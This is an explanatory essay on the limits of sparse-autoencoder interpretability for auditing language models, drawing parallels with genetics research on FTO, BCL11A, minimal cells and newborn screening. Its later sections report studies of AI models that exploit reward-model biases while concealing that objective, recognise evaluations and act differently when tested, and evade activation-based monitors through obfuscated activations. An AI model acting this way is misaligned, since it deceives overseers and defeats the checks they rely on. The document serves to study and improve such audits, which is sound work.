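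This kind of mismatch arises because computations that give the same outputs on ordinary text can give different outputs when an activation is edited. Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, which are always equal in ordinary text, and the output always equals their shared value. The model could be computing the output as a, as b, or as 3a − 2b, since all three formulas fit every observation. If both entries are 1 on some prompt and we set a to 0 without changing b, the output becomes 0, 1 or −2, depending on the formula. Observing more ordinary text would not show which formula the model uses, because a and b are always equal there.

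Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves activations in a direction ordinary text never moves them, data about when latents fire cannot determine how large the edit's effect will be or whether it will raise or lower the output.

Researchers who have the network itself can do better, because they can calculate the effect of a small edit. Let h be the activation, Δ the change that an edit makes to it, and F(h) the output. Then

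change in output ≈ Δ · ∇F(h)

where ∇F(h) is the gradient, a list of how fast the output changes with each entry of h. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for a prompt. Guo and colleagues tested this on four combinations of models and SAEs. In cases where removing a latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall 91 to 97 percent of the time. Predictions from probes fitted to the same latents' activity were right only 17 to 35 percent of the time. A probe that reads only the last token, for example, predicts no change from removing a latent that fires only on earlier tokens. The gradient is exact only for very small edits, so a large one still needs a direct test.

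### Latents that never fire

A latent can point in nearly the same direction as a feature and still not respond to it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested for this in a toy network that had to fit 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs on the network's activations, found the latent closest in direction to each of the 22 features, and then presented the features one at a time. In a good SAE, two of the 22 latents never fired, although their directions matched almost perfectly. Removing a latent that is already at zero changes nothing, so Bal calls such latents causally inert.

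In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 latents were inert, which makes the problem look worse than it is. SAEs with the same settings closely matched only about 11 percent of the features on average, so most of the 17 were probably bad matches. When Bal repeated the experiment under stricter computing conditions, the poor SAE had close matches for 18 features, and three of those 18 latents were inert.

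The two inert latents in the good SAE had the same cause. The toy network had stored a pair of features in opposite directions, w and −w, and the SAE had learned one latent, with direction w, for both. If the first feature is present at strength 2, the activation is 2w and the latent fires. If the second is present at strength 2, the activation is −2w, the encoder computes a negative number, and ReLU turns it into zero. Researchers usually ignore the sign when they compare directions, so the latent looks like an excellent match for both features.

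Steering gave the opposite result from ablation. When Bal forced one of these latents to a negative strength, the output for the feature it had never detected rose by 310 times the average change in the other features. Suppose steering with a similar latent makes a model deceive people. An auditor might then monitor that latent and feel reassured whenever it is inactive, although it never fires when the model deceives someone without being steered. A latent that works for steering needs a separate test before anyone relies on it for monitoring.

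Bal offers little evidence from a real language model. In GPT-2 small, Bal looked for latents that matched 83 concepts. Only seven passed even a lower standard of similarity, and one of those was inert. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

### What a successful edit leaves open

Steering can also change a lot besides its target. In GPT-2 small, steering one of Bal's seven latents typically changed the scores of words related to its concept only about 2.2 times as much as those of words related to the other concepts. That ratio is very uncertain because it comes from only seven latents, but steering was far less precise than in the toy network. If a model behaves deceptively after steering, a side effect might be the cause.

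An edit can even work through a route that the model never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a case, which can be simplified to two numbers, p and q. The first, p, records whether a concept is present, but later layers ignore it. Changing q would affect the output, but q is always 0 on ordinary text. The direction halfway between p and q tracks the concept because p does.

The researchers then take a prompt without the concept, where (p, q) is (0, 0), and one with it, where (p, q) is (1, 0). They copy the second activation's component along their direction into the first, which gives (½, ½). The output changes because q is no longer 0. But the model does not use p, and q did not carry the concept until the researchers copied it there, so the change does not show how the model uses the concept, even though it seems to.

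Controls can catch some of these mistakes. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing an edit with others of the same size, replacing a latent's strength with values that occur naturally, and measuring unintended effects. The fact-editing test in Korznikov and colleagues' study shows why a comparison is necessary. Researchers copy some latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", aiming to change the model's output so that it places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. They train a filter to select which latents to copy. Even with fixed random directions, the filter selected combinations that scored between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with about 0.73 for an ordinary SAE.

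Templeton and colleagues' warning about lying applies here. A latent that activates on stories about fraud is evidence that the model represents the concept of lying. If steering the latent makes the model lie, the model is able to lie. Neither result shows that the model lied in a particular conversation, or that the latent contributed to what it said there. To establish that, researchers have to trace how the model produced its answer in that conversation.

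### Tracing an answer through the network

The best-known tool for this is the attribution graph, a diagram of how a model's latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has six steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the activation that enters a block and, unlike an SAE, predicts what that block and later ones will add instead of rebuilding what it read. Its latents therefore stand in for part of the computation. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million latents.
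2. Run the model on one prompt with the substitute in place. Copy the original model's attention patterns, and add back everything the substitute gets wrong, so that the output matches the original exactly.
3. Calculate how strongly each active latent pushes each later latent and the output.
4. Remove the latents and connections that have little influence on the answer.
5. Group latents with related meanings by hand and label the groups.
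6. Suppress or replace groups in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

The third step works because copying the attention patterns makes the connections additive. If aₛ is the strength of an earlier latent s, and wₛₜ is the weight of its connection to a later latent t, then the total input to t is

hₜ = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + a₃w₃ₜ + …

The sum also includes the input tokens and the corrections from the second step. Each term is one arrow in the graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports that even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The paper's standard settings remove about nine tenths of the latents and reduce the share of the behavior explained by about 20 percent.

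One of the simplest graphs shows how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorized the answer or worked it out in two stages. In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The Texas latents and the capital-naming latents then both promote "Austin". Some connections also run directly from Dallas to Austin, so memorization is part of the explanation too.

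Lindsey and colleagues tested this account in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, but those for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital. They also replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

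The swap is better evidence than an ordinary steering experiment because it tests a specific prediction. If the Texas latents supply the state and other latents supply the request for its capital, replacing the Texas latents with another state's should produce that state's capital. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento". Some of the paper's other checks are less informative because the way the researchers made the edits guaranteed that certain effects inside the network would agree with the graph. They therefore place the most weight on changes in the model's output.

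### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and they believe even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. For an auditor, the failures matter as much as the successes, because a harmful behavior might be among the cases the method cannot explain.

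The corrections contain some of what is missing. In Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. The corrections make the output exact, but researchers cannot interpret them, and the graph cannot show where they came from. Without corrections or copied attention patterns, the substitute does much worse. Ameisen and colleagues tested such a substitute for an 18-layer model. On prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but without much confidence, the substitute chose the same token half of the time.

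The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. In one example, the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", given its first letter. The word "National" had very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns.

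A substitute can also produce the right answer by different steps from the original model. In one graph, a single group of latents replaced what may have been a long series of steps in the original, in which Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforced each other. To check for such differences, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs still helped predict which latents would affect which others. The predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing a latent, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

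*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) has since reduced one of these gaps by introducing a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and include the results in attribution graphs. Auditors need this method for cases like the one in which features for harm and refusal kept Haiku's attention away from the correct answer.

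A better graph would still describe one prompt at a time. One of the Texas latents in the Dallas example responds mainly to text about law and government in Texas. The connection to law was irrelevant to naming the capital, but could be essential on another prompt. To claim that a latent never contributes to deception, an auditor would need to know its role on every prompt. Lindsey and colleagues are cautious even about weaker claims, writing that if their methods found no problems, this would justify only "a very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous.

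### What training selects

A circuit shows what a latent contributes now, but a part's selected-effect function depends on its history. Lindsey and colleagues compare training with evolution because both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms nobody designed.

A direction in a network can have a function somewhat as an organ does. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower its loss. If a direction grew stronger because later layers used it to predict words, that use helps explain why the direction is there, much as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Developers can also save copies of a model during training, remove the direction from each copy and measure what it contributed at that point, whereas biologists have no comparable record for the heart.

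Evolution works on a population whose members leave different numbers of descendants, while training changes all the weights of one network together. A useless direction may persist because it was in the random starting weights, or because it comes with a useful one. However, many developers shrink every weight slightly at each training step, which tends to weaken connections that don't help, somewhat as mutations erode DNA that selection doesn't protect.

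The parallel is weakest for the latents, because researchers fit the SAE after the model's training, which therefore never acted on them. If a latent has a selected effect of its own, it is reconstructing the model's activations. A latent may correspond to a direction in the model that was useful during training, but researchers have to show that it does. The "trainers" latent had a clear description even though it came from a network that had never been trained.

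Even with an accurate history, an auditor may not know which latents to watch. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong, and the model answered "Chocolate" when someone asked for the best soup ingredient in one word.

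The model had latents that represented the flaws in reward models, and suppressing them changed the answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables". The attribution graph showed that these latents contributed only weakly to "chocolate", but an auditor who saw only the suppression result might have concluded that they explained the answer. Latents for other cooking topics, such as herbs, had stronger connections to "chocolate". Training had apparently turned part of the strategy into a habit, which is consistent with Smith's argument about tacit representation. Promoting chocolate was then arguably one of the selected effects of those connections, but a description based on the text that activates the herb latents would not mention it.

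### An outside check from biology

Researchers who study language models have no independent list of the concepts and connections they should find. For models of gene activity, researchers can use decades of biologists' records of which genes work together and which control others. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used those records to check SAEs trained on Geneformer and scGPT. Geneformer and scGPT each learned to predict part of a cell's gene activity from the rest, using data from about 30 million individual cells.

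The SAEs produced about 82,500 live latents for Geneformer and 24,500 for scGPT. For each latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether they overlapped with known gene sets more than chance would explain. Depending on the model and layer, between 29 and 59 percent of the latents matched at least one set. One latent responded most to CDK1, CDC20 and other cell division genes. Another responded to genes for copying and repairing DNA.

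This is better evidence than a language model's approval of a label, since the gene sets come from outside Geneformer. But genes that work together also tend to be active together in the data, so some latents might match known sets even if Geneformer hasn't learned much. Running the same analysis on an untrained Geneformer would help show how many.

Kendiukhov also removed 50 latents from Geneformer one at a time. The model's predictions typically changed 2.36 times as much for genes in the set that matched the latent as for other genes. For the most specific latent, the ratio was 114.5. All 50 had many matches in the databases, so a typical latent might have less specific effects. Still, the result shows that the model uses at least some latents in ways that fit their labels.

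Kendiukhov found much weaker evidence that the latents captured regulation. Biologists know many of the genes that particular transcription factors control. Kendiukhov used data from experiments in which researchers had reduced the activity of individual genes, including 48 transcription factors. If the models had learned which genes a factor controls, reducing that factor's activity should have specifically affected the latents connected with those genes. This happened for only three of the 48. If each test had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, we would expect two or three to pass by chance.

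Kendiukhov had trained the SAE on cells of a single type, which might have explained the result. Training on cells from several tissues raised the number only to five, and Kendiukhov concludes that the models themselves contain little information about regulation. The models might instead store this information in a form that an SAE does not capture. In either case, the latents mostly identify groups of genes that are active together. Genes in such a group might control one another, or they might all respond to a gene outside it, and the catalog does not show which.

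## From gene lists to mechanisms

The human genome sequence was finished by 2003, and biologists have since been working out what its parts do. They usually start with a genome-wide association study, which reads hundreds of thousands of positions where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter. Geneticists call these differences variants. For each variant, researchers test whether people with one letter tend to have more of some trait than people with the other. The method needs no theory of the trait, so it can point to genes that nobody suspected.

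A genome-wide association study finds correlations. People inherit neighboring variants together, so one variant that affects a trait makes its harmless neighbors look equally important. Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015) report in *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans* that 93 percent of the strongest associations lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins. Variants there may act on a gene some distance away, and the nearest gene is often the wrong one, according to a 2022 review, *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses*.

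### The obesity variants in FTO

The strongest genetic association with obesity was found in a search for diabetes genes. *A common variant in the FTO gene is associated with body mass* (2007) reports that the association was replicated in 13 groups with 38,759 participants. The 16 percent of adults with two copies of the risk version weighed about 3 kilograms more than those with none, and their odds of obesity were 1.67 times as high.

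The variants lie inside a gene called FTO, which made it the obvious candidate. Experiments seemed to confirm this, because changing how much FTO mice produced also changed their weight. But nobody could link the human variants to FTO's activity. A gene can affect weight even if these variants act through a different gene, just as steering a latent can change a model's output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. By 2015, other researchers had proposed that the variants act through IRX3 in the pancreas or brain, RBL2 in white blood cells or RPGRIP1L in the brain.

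The association was not enough to settle the matter, because it involved 89 variants spread over about 47,000 letters of DNA, and Europeans who have one of them usually have the rest.

A better lead came from the way DNA folds. *Translation of genome-wide association study*, a 2024 review, describes how researchers found that the stretch of FTO containing the variants touches IRX3, a gene about half a million DNA letters away. In human brain samples, the variants were associated with IRX3 activity but not FTO activity. Mice without IRX3 weighed 25 to 30 percent less than normal mice.

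Claussnitzer and colleagues then tried to trace the whole path from a single letter to body fat:

1. **The cell type.** They consulted public maps of DNA activity in 127 cell types. In the precursors of fat cells, the stretch contained an unusually long enhancer. The risk version of this enhancer was 2.4 times as active as the other version.
2. **The genes.** Maps of DNA folding gave eight candidates. In fat-cell precursors from donors with and without the risk version, IRX3 and IRX5 differed in activity.
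3. **What the genes do.** Reducing the activity of IRX3 or IRX5 in cells from people with the risk version made the cells burn about seven times as much energy as heat. Increasing it in other people's cells had the opposite effect.
4. **The variant.** A comparison with other species singled out a variant called rs1421085. A protein named ARID5B, which keeps the enhancer quiet, binds there if the letter is T but not if it is C.
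5. **The test.** They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change only that letter. Changing T to C doubled the activity of IRX3 and IRX5, and changing it back undid the effect. In cells with the risk version, changing C to T restored heat production.

The last step separated one variant from its 88 neighbors, which would have been difficult with any number of additional participants. The result is strong evidence about the repaired cells, but they came from one patient, and heat production in a dish is several steps away from a person's weight.

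The effect was also easy to miss because it appeared only in fat-cell precursors, early in their development. Researchers who had measured whole fat tissue had found no difference. An auditor who removes a latent on the wrong prompts could miss its effect in the same way.

Later work complicated the explanation. Sobreira, Joslin and colleagues (2021), in *Extensive pleiotropism and allelic heterogeneity mediate metabolic effects of IRX3 and IRX5*, tested 87 of the variants and confirmed that four, each in a different enhancer, changed enhancer activity in fat-cell precursors. Two of the four also did so in neurons. Deleting the corresponding stretch of DNA in mice lowered the activity of Irx3 and Irx5 in fat-cell precursors and in the embryonic brain, but not in mature fat cells or the adult brain region they examined.

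They also found effects on appetite. Mice without Irx3 had a weaker preference for sugar, and among 118,950 customers of the testing company 23andMe, the C at rs1421085 correlated with a preference for sweet food over salty. Some researchers had attributed the variant's association with obesity to fat, and others to the brain. Marcelo Nóbrega, one of the study's senior researchers, said that "in fact, everyone was right" in UChicago Medicine's article *Expression of obesity-associated genes correlate with metabolic and behavioral changes*.

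In 2025, researchers still disagreed about how IRX3 acts in fat cells. Bjune, Laber and colleagues (2025), in *IRX3 controls a SUMOylation-dependent differentiation switch in adipocyte precursor cells*, describe another group's experiments in which IRX3 increased heat production instead of reducing it. They suggest the results conflict because mouse cells that lack IRX3 entirely mostly fail to become fat cells and lean toward becoming bone, which could hide any effect on heat. Eighteen years after the association was found, researchers agreed on the main genes but not on everything those genes do. Biologists now know of more than 1,100 places in the genome associated with body mass index, and few have received this much attention.

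### From BCL11A to a treatment

Work on sickle cell disease started from a better position because its cause was already known. A mutation changes adult hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Before birth, people make a different, fetal form, which the mutation does not affect. *Clinical Trial Landscape of Gene-Edited Autologous Hematopoietic Stem Cells for Hemoglobinopathies*, a 2026 review, explains that some people continue to make fetal hemoglobin as adults, and that those who also inherit the sickle cell mutation have milder disease. Doctors might therefore treat the disease by restarting production of fetal hemoglobin.

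In 2007, a comparison of people with very high and very low numbers of red cells containing fetal hemoglobin pointed to BCL11A, the gene for a transcription factor. The region accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in those numbers. In *Genome-wide association study shows BCL11A associated with persistent fetal hemoglobin* (2008), Busonero, Crisponi and colleagues scanned 362,129 variants in 4,305 Sardinians and found the same gene. They also showed that the variant was associated with fetal hemoglobin in people with sickle cell disease.

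The first evidence of a mechanism followed within the year. *Human fetal hemoglobin expression is regulated by the developmental stage-specific repressor BCL11A* (2008) reports that people whose variants gave them more fetal hemoglobin had less BCL11A. When the researchers reduced BCL11A in adult red-cell precursors, the cells made more fetal hemoglobin, so BCL11A was helping to suppress it.

Disabling the gene then reversed the effects of the disease in mice. However, people also need BCL11A for their immune systems and brain development, as *Curing Sickle Cell Disease by Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell (HSC) Transplantation* notes, so a treatment would have to leave the gene working in other tissues. *An erythroid enhancer of BCL11A subject to genetic variation determines fetal hemoglobin level* (2013) proposed using gene editing to target an enhancer that the gene relies on in developing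 red blood cells. The associated variants lie in this enhancer. Each variant has only a modest effect, but the enhancer itself is essential in those cells.

The next task was to find the best place to cut. *BCL11A*, a 2019 review, describes how Matthew Canver and colleagues screened the enhancer with a large pool of guide molecules, each directing CRISPR to a different spot. One important spot was the binding site of another transcription factor, GATA1. *CRISPR technology in human diseases* cites an experiment in which editing this site raised fetal hemoglobin from 13.9 to 47.5 percent.

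The US Food and Drug Administration approved Casgevy, a treatment based on this work, in December 2023. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, edit the enhancer and return the cells after chemotherapy has made room for them. At the time of approval, 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up had gone at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

It had taken sixteen years. In 2021, with trials already under way, *Pathogenic BCL11A variants provide insights into the mechanisms of human fetal hemoglobin silencing* noted that researchers still had not fully defined how BCL11A silences fetal hemoglobin.

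This case differs from FTO partly because the trait is simpler. According to *The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease*, a 2026 review, variants in just three regions account for up to half of the heritable variation in fetal hemoglobin, an unusually large share for so few regions. Researchers can also measure the result in a blood sample. And a treatment needs only one place where an intervention reliably works. A developer trying to reduce a known bad behavior has a similar task, but an auditor trying to show that a behavior can never occur has to account for every route to it.

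### Essential genes without an explanation

A very small organism should be easy to explain if the number of parts were the main difficulty. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute tested this in a bacterium, starting from a synthetic genome with 901 genes. They disrupted genes to see which ones the cell could lose, then built a genome with 473. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, grew in a rich laboratory broth but took about three hours to divide instead of one.

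Its builders had the complete sequence and knew that nearly every gene in it mattered. Yet *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that they could not assign a specific function to 149 of the genes, about 31 percent. They had a general idea of what 84 of these did, such as the type of reaction involved, but knew nothing useful about the other 65.

Ten years later, the list of unknowns is shorter. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) proposes functions for about a quarter of the 56 proteins that still had no known function, based on how their sequences and predicted shapes compare with those of known proteins. If all these proposals are right, roughly 40 of the cell's 438 proteins remain unexplained.

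Some of the proposals also don't establish what the protein is for. One essential protein resembles others that move fatty molecules across a membrane, but the cell appears to have a different system for the same job. Nobody knows why such a small cell would need both. Another protein probably imports something, which could be a sugar or a building block of DNA.

Deleting an essential gene kills the cell or slows its growth, whatever the gene does, so the experiment reveals little about the gene's function. Ablation in a language model can have the same limitation. If removing a latent makes all the model's answers worse, the latent matters, but researchers still have to find out why.

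The opposite mistake is possible too. A cell can survive losing either of two genes that do the same job but die if it loses both, so the designers of the minimal genome had to avoid deleting both genes in such a pair. Networks often compensate for a missing latent in much the same way.

### Many small effects

Some traits may have no short explanation. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An Expanded View of Complex Traits*, estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect human height. They proposed an "omnigenic" model, in which a limited set of "core" genes affects a trait directly, but genes regulate one another so extensively that nearly any gene active in the relevant cells can also affect the trait slightly, through the core genes. Because there are so many of these peripheral genes, they account for most of the inherited variation.

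Wray and colleagues objected in 2018 that biologists have no clear way to tell core genes from peripheral ones, and that a common disease may not have a small set of core genes. Both sides agree that very many variants contribute, which is the point that matters most for a catalog.

Suppose that 10,000 latents each raise the log-odds of a deceptive answer by 0.001. Removing one of them changes the odds by a factor of

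e^0.001 ≈ 1.001

which an auditor would almost certainly miss. Together they change the odds by a factor of

e^10 ≈ 22,000

An auditor who tested every entry in a complete catalog separately would find no latent responsible for deception. This is an extreme case, since the effects all point the same way and add up, but it is still possible, and a search for one or a few deception latents would miss it. The genetic version also makes it less clear what an auditor would mean by claiming that a feature of interest is uninvolved. If nearly every feature slightly affects nearly every answer, no such feature is strictly uninvolved, and the auditor has to decide how much involvement is too much.

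When medical geneticists find a rare variant in a gene linked to disease and cannot tell whether it is harmful, they report a "variant of uncertain significance". *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance in Hereditary Disease Genetic Testing* (Chen, Facio and colleagues, 2023) examined the test results of about 1.7 million people. About 41 percent had at least one such variant, and about 32 percent had such variants but no other notable finding.

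Testing more genes turned up more uncertain variants per person, which nobody could interpret. When laboratories later managed to classify an uncertain variant, it was harmless about 80 percent of the time. That is mildly reassuring for patients, but it would not help an auditor much, because guaranteeing safety would require ruling out the other 20 percent.

### Screening newborns by their DNA

Newborn screening is probably the closest thing in genetics to a safety audit. Nearly all babies in the United States have a blood test for rare metabolic disorders, in which the body cannot process some component of food properly. The test measures chemicals that build up in the blood when a baby has one of these disorders. In principle, a laboratory could instead look for harmful variants in the baby's genes.

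Adhikari, Gallagher and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods in *The role of exome sequencing in newborn screening for inborn errors of metabolism*. They obtained stored blood spots for nearly all the babies known to have one of the disorders among the 4.5 million born in California during the study period. They then sequenced the exome, the part of the genome that codes for proteins.

| | Blood chemistry | Exome sequencing |
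|---|---|---|
| Affected babies detected (sensitivity) | 99.0% | 88% |
| Unaffected babies cleared (specificity) | 99.8% | 98.4% |

The differences are larger than they look. If 300 babies in a million have one of the disorders and these rates hold for all newborns, the blood test would miss three affected babies per million and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Sequencing would miss 36 and raise about 16,000.

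Most of these disorders result from damage to a single known gene, so they should be favorable cases for sequencing. Most also require two harmful variants in that gene, but some affected babies did not have two that were recognizably harmful. Adhikari and colleagues concluded that sequencing was not good enough to be the main test for most of the disorders. It was useful as a second test because it could rule out some of the blood test's false alarms and sometimes gave a more precise diagnosis.

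A language model's behavior corresponds to a baby's blood chemistry, so the result suggests that auditors should not replace a good behavioral test with an examination of the model's internal parts. Unlike blood chemistry, though, a model's behavior might change because it is being measured. An auditor may therefore need internal evidence in exactly the cases where the behavioral test is unreliable, although this need does not make the evidence more accurate.

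### What the shared reference made possible

The genome sequence was still valuable. The research on FTO depended on public resources at almost every step, including the activity maps, the folding maps and the genomes of other species. A small group could consult records from 127 cell types without collecting them itself.

A common reference also lets separate groups discuss the same thing. The name rs1421085 refers to the same position in the genome in every laboratory, so Sobreira and colleagues could retest the letter that Claussnitzer and colleagues had edited. In *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry to cellular, metabolic, and organismal phenotypes*, Laber, Forcisi and colleagues deleted the surrounding element in mice and confirmed that the element affects Irx3, Irx5 and fat cells' energy production. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge latent's number identifies it in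 only one dictionary.

Systems that predict what a variant will do are now trained on these records. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Google DeepMind. AlphaGenome takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements of the kind that ENCODE made, such as where proteins bind and how much RNA a cell produces. To assess a variant, researchers run the system on the DNA with and without the variant and compare the predictions. AlphaGenome equaled or beat the best competing systems in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects.

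AlphaGenome can also suggest how a mutation acts. Some patients with a form of leukemia have mutations near a gene called TAL1. The system predicted that these mutations activate the gene. By changing the surrounding DNA letters one at a time, the researchers found that the predicted activation depended on a new binding site for a protein called MYB. Biologists had already worked out that mechanism in the laboratory, so it is a good sign that the system recovered it. For a variant with no known mechanism, the same output would be a hypothesis to test.

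The system's developers say it also still has trouble with regulatory elements more than about 100,000 letters from the gene they control. The FTO variants are about half a million letters from IRX3 and 1.2 million from IRX5. The second distance is more than the system can read at once.

Another recent system, Evo 2, has brought the two fields together. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues introduced it in 2025, having trained it to predict the next letter of DNA on trillions of letters from all domains of life. It can help judge whether a variant is harmful, even without training on labeled examples of harmful variants. To find out what it had learned, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and found latents for the boundaries of protein-coding stretches and for transcription factor binding sites.

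### Where the comparison fails

Experiments are far easier on neural networks than on cells. Claussnitzer and colleagues needed donated tissue, specially bred mice and an editing tool that did not exist when researchers first reported the FTO association. An interpretability researcher can change one number in a model, run the same prompt again, record every activation that follows and undo the change. Swapping Texas latents for California latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku tested the same kind of specific prediction as editing rs1421085, and researchers can repeat such a swap on thousands of prompts.

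This should make it much faster to get from parts to mechanisms, though perhaps not equally at every step. Much of the delay with FTO came from not knowing which gene, cell type or stage of development to examine. Fast experiments help with that only if researchers can tell when they are looking in the right place.

Biologists have an advantage of their own because the human genome hardly changes. Any two people share almost all of their sequence, so the 2007 finding about FTO still applies to babies born today. Language models are replaced much sooner. Templeton and colleagues published their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet the following month. If explaining a behavior thoroughly takes even two years, the explanation may describe a model that few people still use.

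How serious this problem is depends on how much of the catalog still applies after the model changes. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons mostly keep their functions when developers finetune a model, so a catalog could still apply after finetuning. A model trained from scratch has new weights, so researchers would have to match its features to the old model's before reusing any explanations.

The other difference is that a network can change in response to the audit, though genetics has a rough parallel in malaria. Many rapid tests detect HRP2, a protein that the main malaria parasite releases into the blood, but some parasites have lost the gene for it. Patients who carry these parasites can test negative and go untreated. This gives the parasites an advantage even though they can't be aware of the test, and they have become common in parts of Africa.

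Training could do something similar to a language model. If developers penalize a model whenever a deception latent fires, training can lower the penalty by making the model more honest or by moving the same information to directions that the latent does not detect. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed that activations are flexible enough to allow the second outcome. The paper reports a search for inputs that would make a model comply with harmful requests without alerting a monitor that read its activations. The monitor's detection rate fell from 100 percent to zero, while the attacks still worked 90 percent of the time.

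They were trying to defeat the monitor, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would have this effect. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping an auditor's tools out of training. But if they audit several versions of a model and release the one with the cleanest result, they are still selecting for models that pass the audit, and some may pass because the tools miss what is wrong with them.

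## What features have contributed to audits

Since 2025, researchers have used latents to audit commercial models and models with planted behaviors, often alongside simpler tools. These audits are a practical test of whether a more complete catalog would help. It would have helped if an audit failed because a latent was missing, but not if the auditors overlooked a latent they had or a simpler method gave the same answer.

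### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku without telling them what was wrong with it. This was the model that named chocolate as the best soup ingredient. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. The researchers first trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The preference for chocolate was harmless, but other biases were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The teams had to find the objective behind the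 odd behaviors, which was to do whatever reward models would score highly.

Three teams succeeded, using SAEs, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, failed. This suggests that access matters, but the successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the result does not show which of these they needed.

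Later experiments replaced the teams with AI agents, which researchers can run many times with different tools. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agents found the objective 42 percent of the time when researchers pooled the findings of many runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents and failed with one trained on text that did not. An agent that looks up a latent reads the passages that activate it, so the successful SAE may have done little more than help agents find the invented documents.

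Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an SAE they had trained only on generic text. It had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents reported none for the idea that these were known biases of reward models. The SAE did not reliably help the agents, whatever other tools they had. But agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately.

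A more complete catalog would probably have helped here, because the missing latent was the one that tied the others together. But a larger dictionary trained on the same generic text might still have lacked it, since Templeton and colleagues found that a concept rarely gets its own latent unless it appears often enough there. The researchers could have added the invented documents to the SAE's training text, but an auditor who has those documents could find the answer by searching them.

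### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic audited the internals of the model, which had no planted objective, before releasing it. The company believes nobody had done this before with a leading model. During training, the model had said more and more often that it was being tested. Models rarely do anything harmful when they say this, so good behavior in tests might not carry over to real use. Discarding the answers that mention a test would not solve the problem if the model could also recognize a test without saying so.

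To check whether the model recognized tests without saying so, the researchers trained an SAE on its middle layer. They ran an early and a final version of the model on scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, and ranked the latents by how much more active they were in the final version. Latents for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety each reached the top ten on at least one set of scenarios. The latent for fake content ranked first in one set. The researchers had measured only the prompts in that set, so the latent could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

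The researchers then suppressed these latents to see how the model would behave if it treated the scenarios as real. They also tried six other latents and four directions that required no SAE. They computed one of these directions by subtracting the model's activation for a sentence announcing a real scenario from its activation for a sentence announcing a fictional one.

| Scenarios | Unaltered model mentions a test | Harmful actions, unaltered | Harmful actions, after suppression |
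|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
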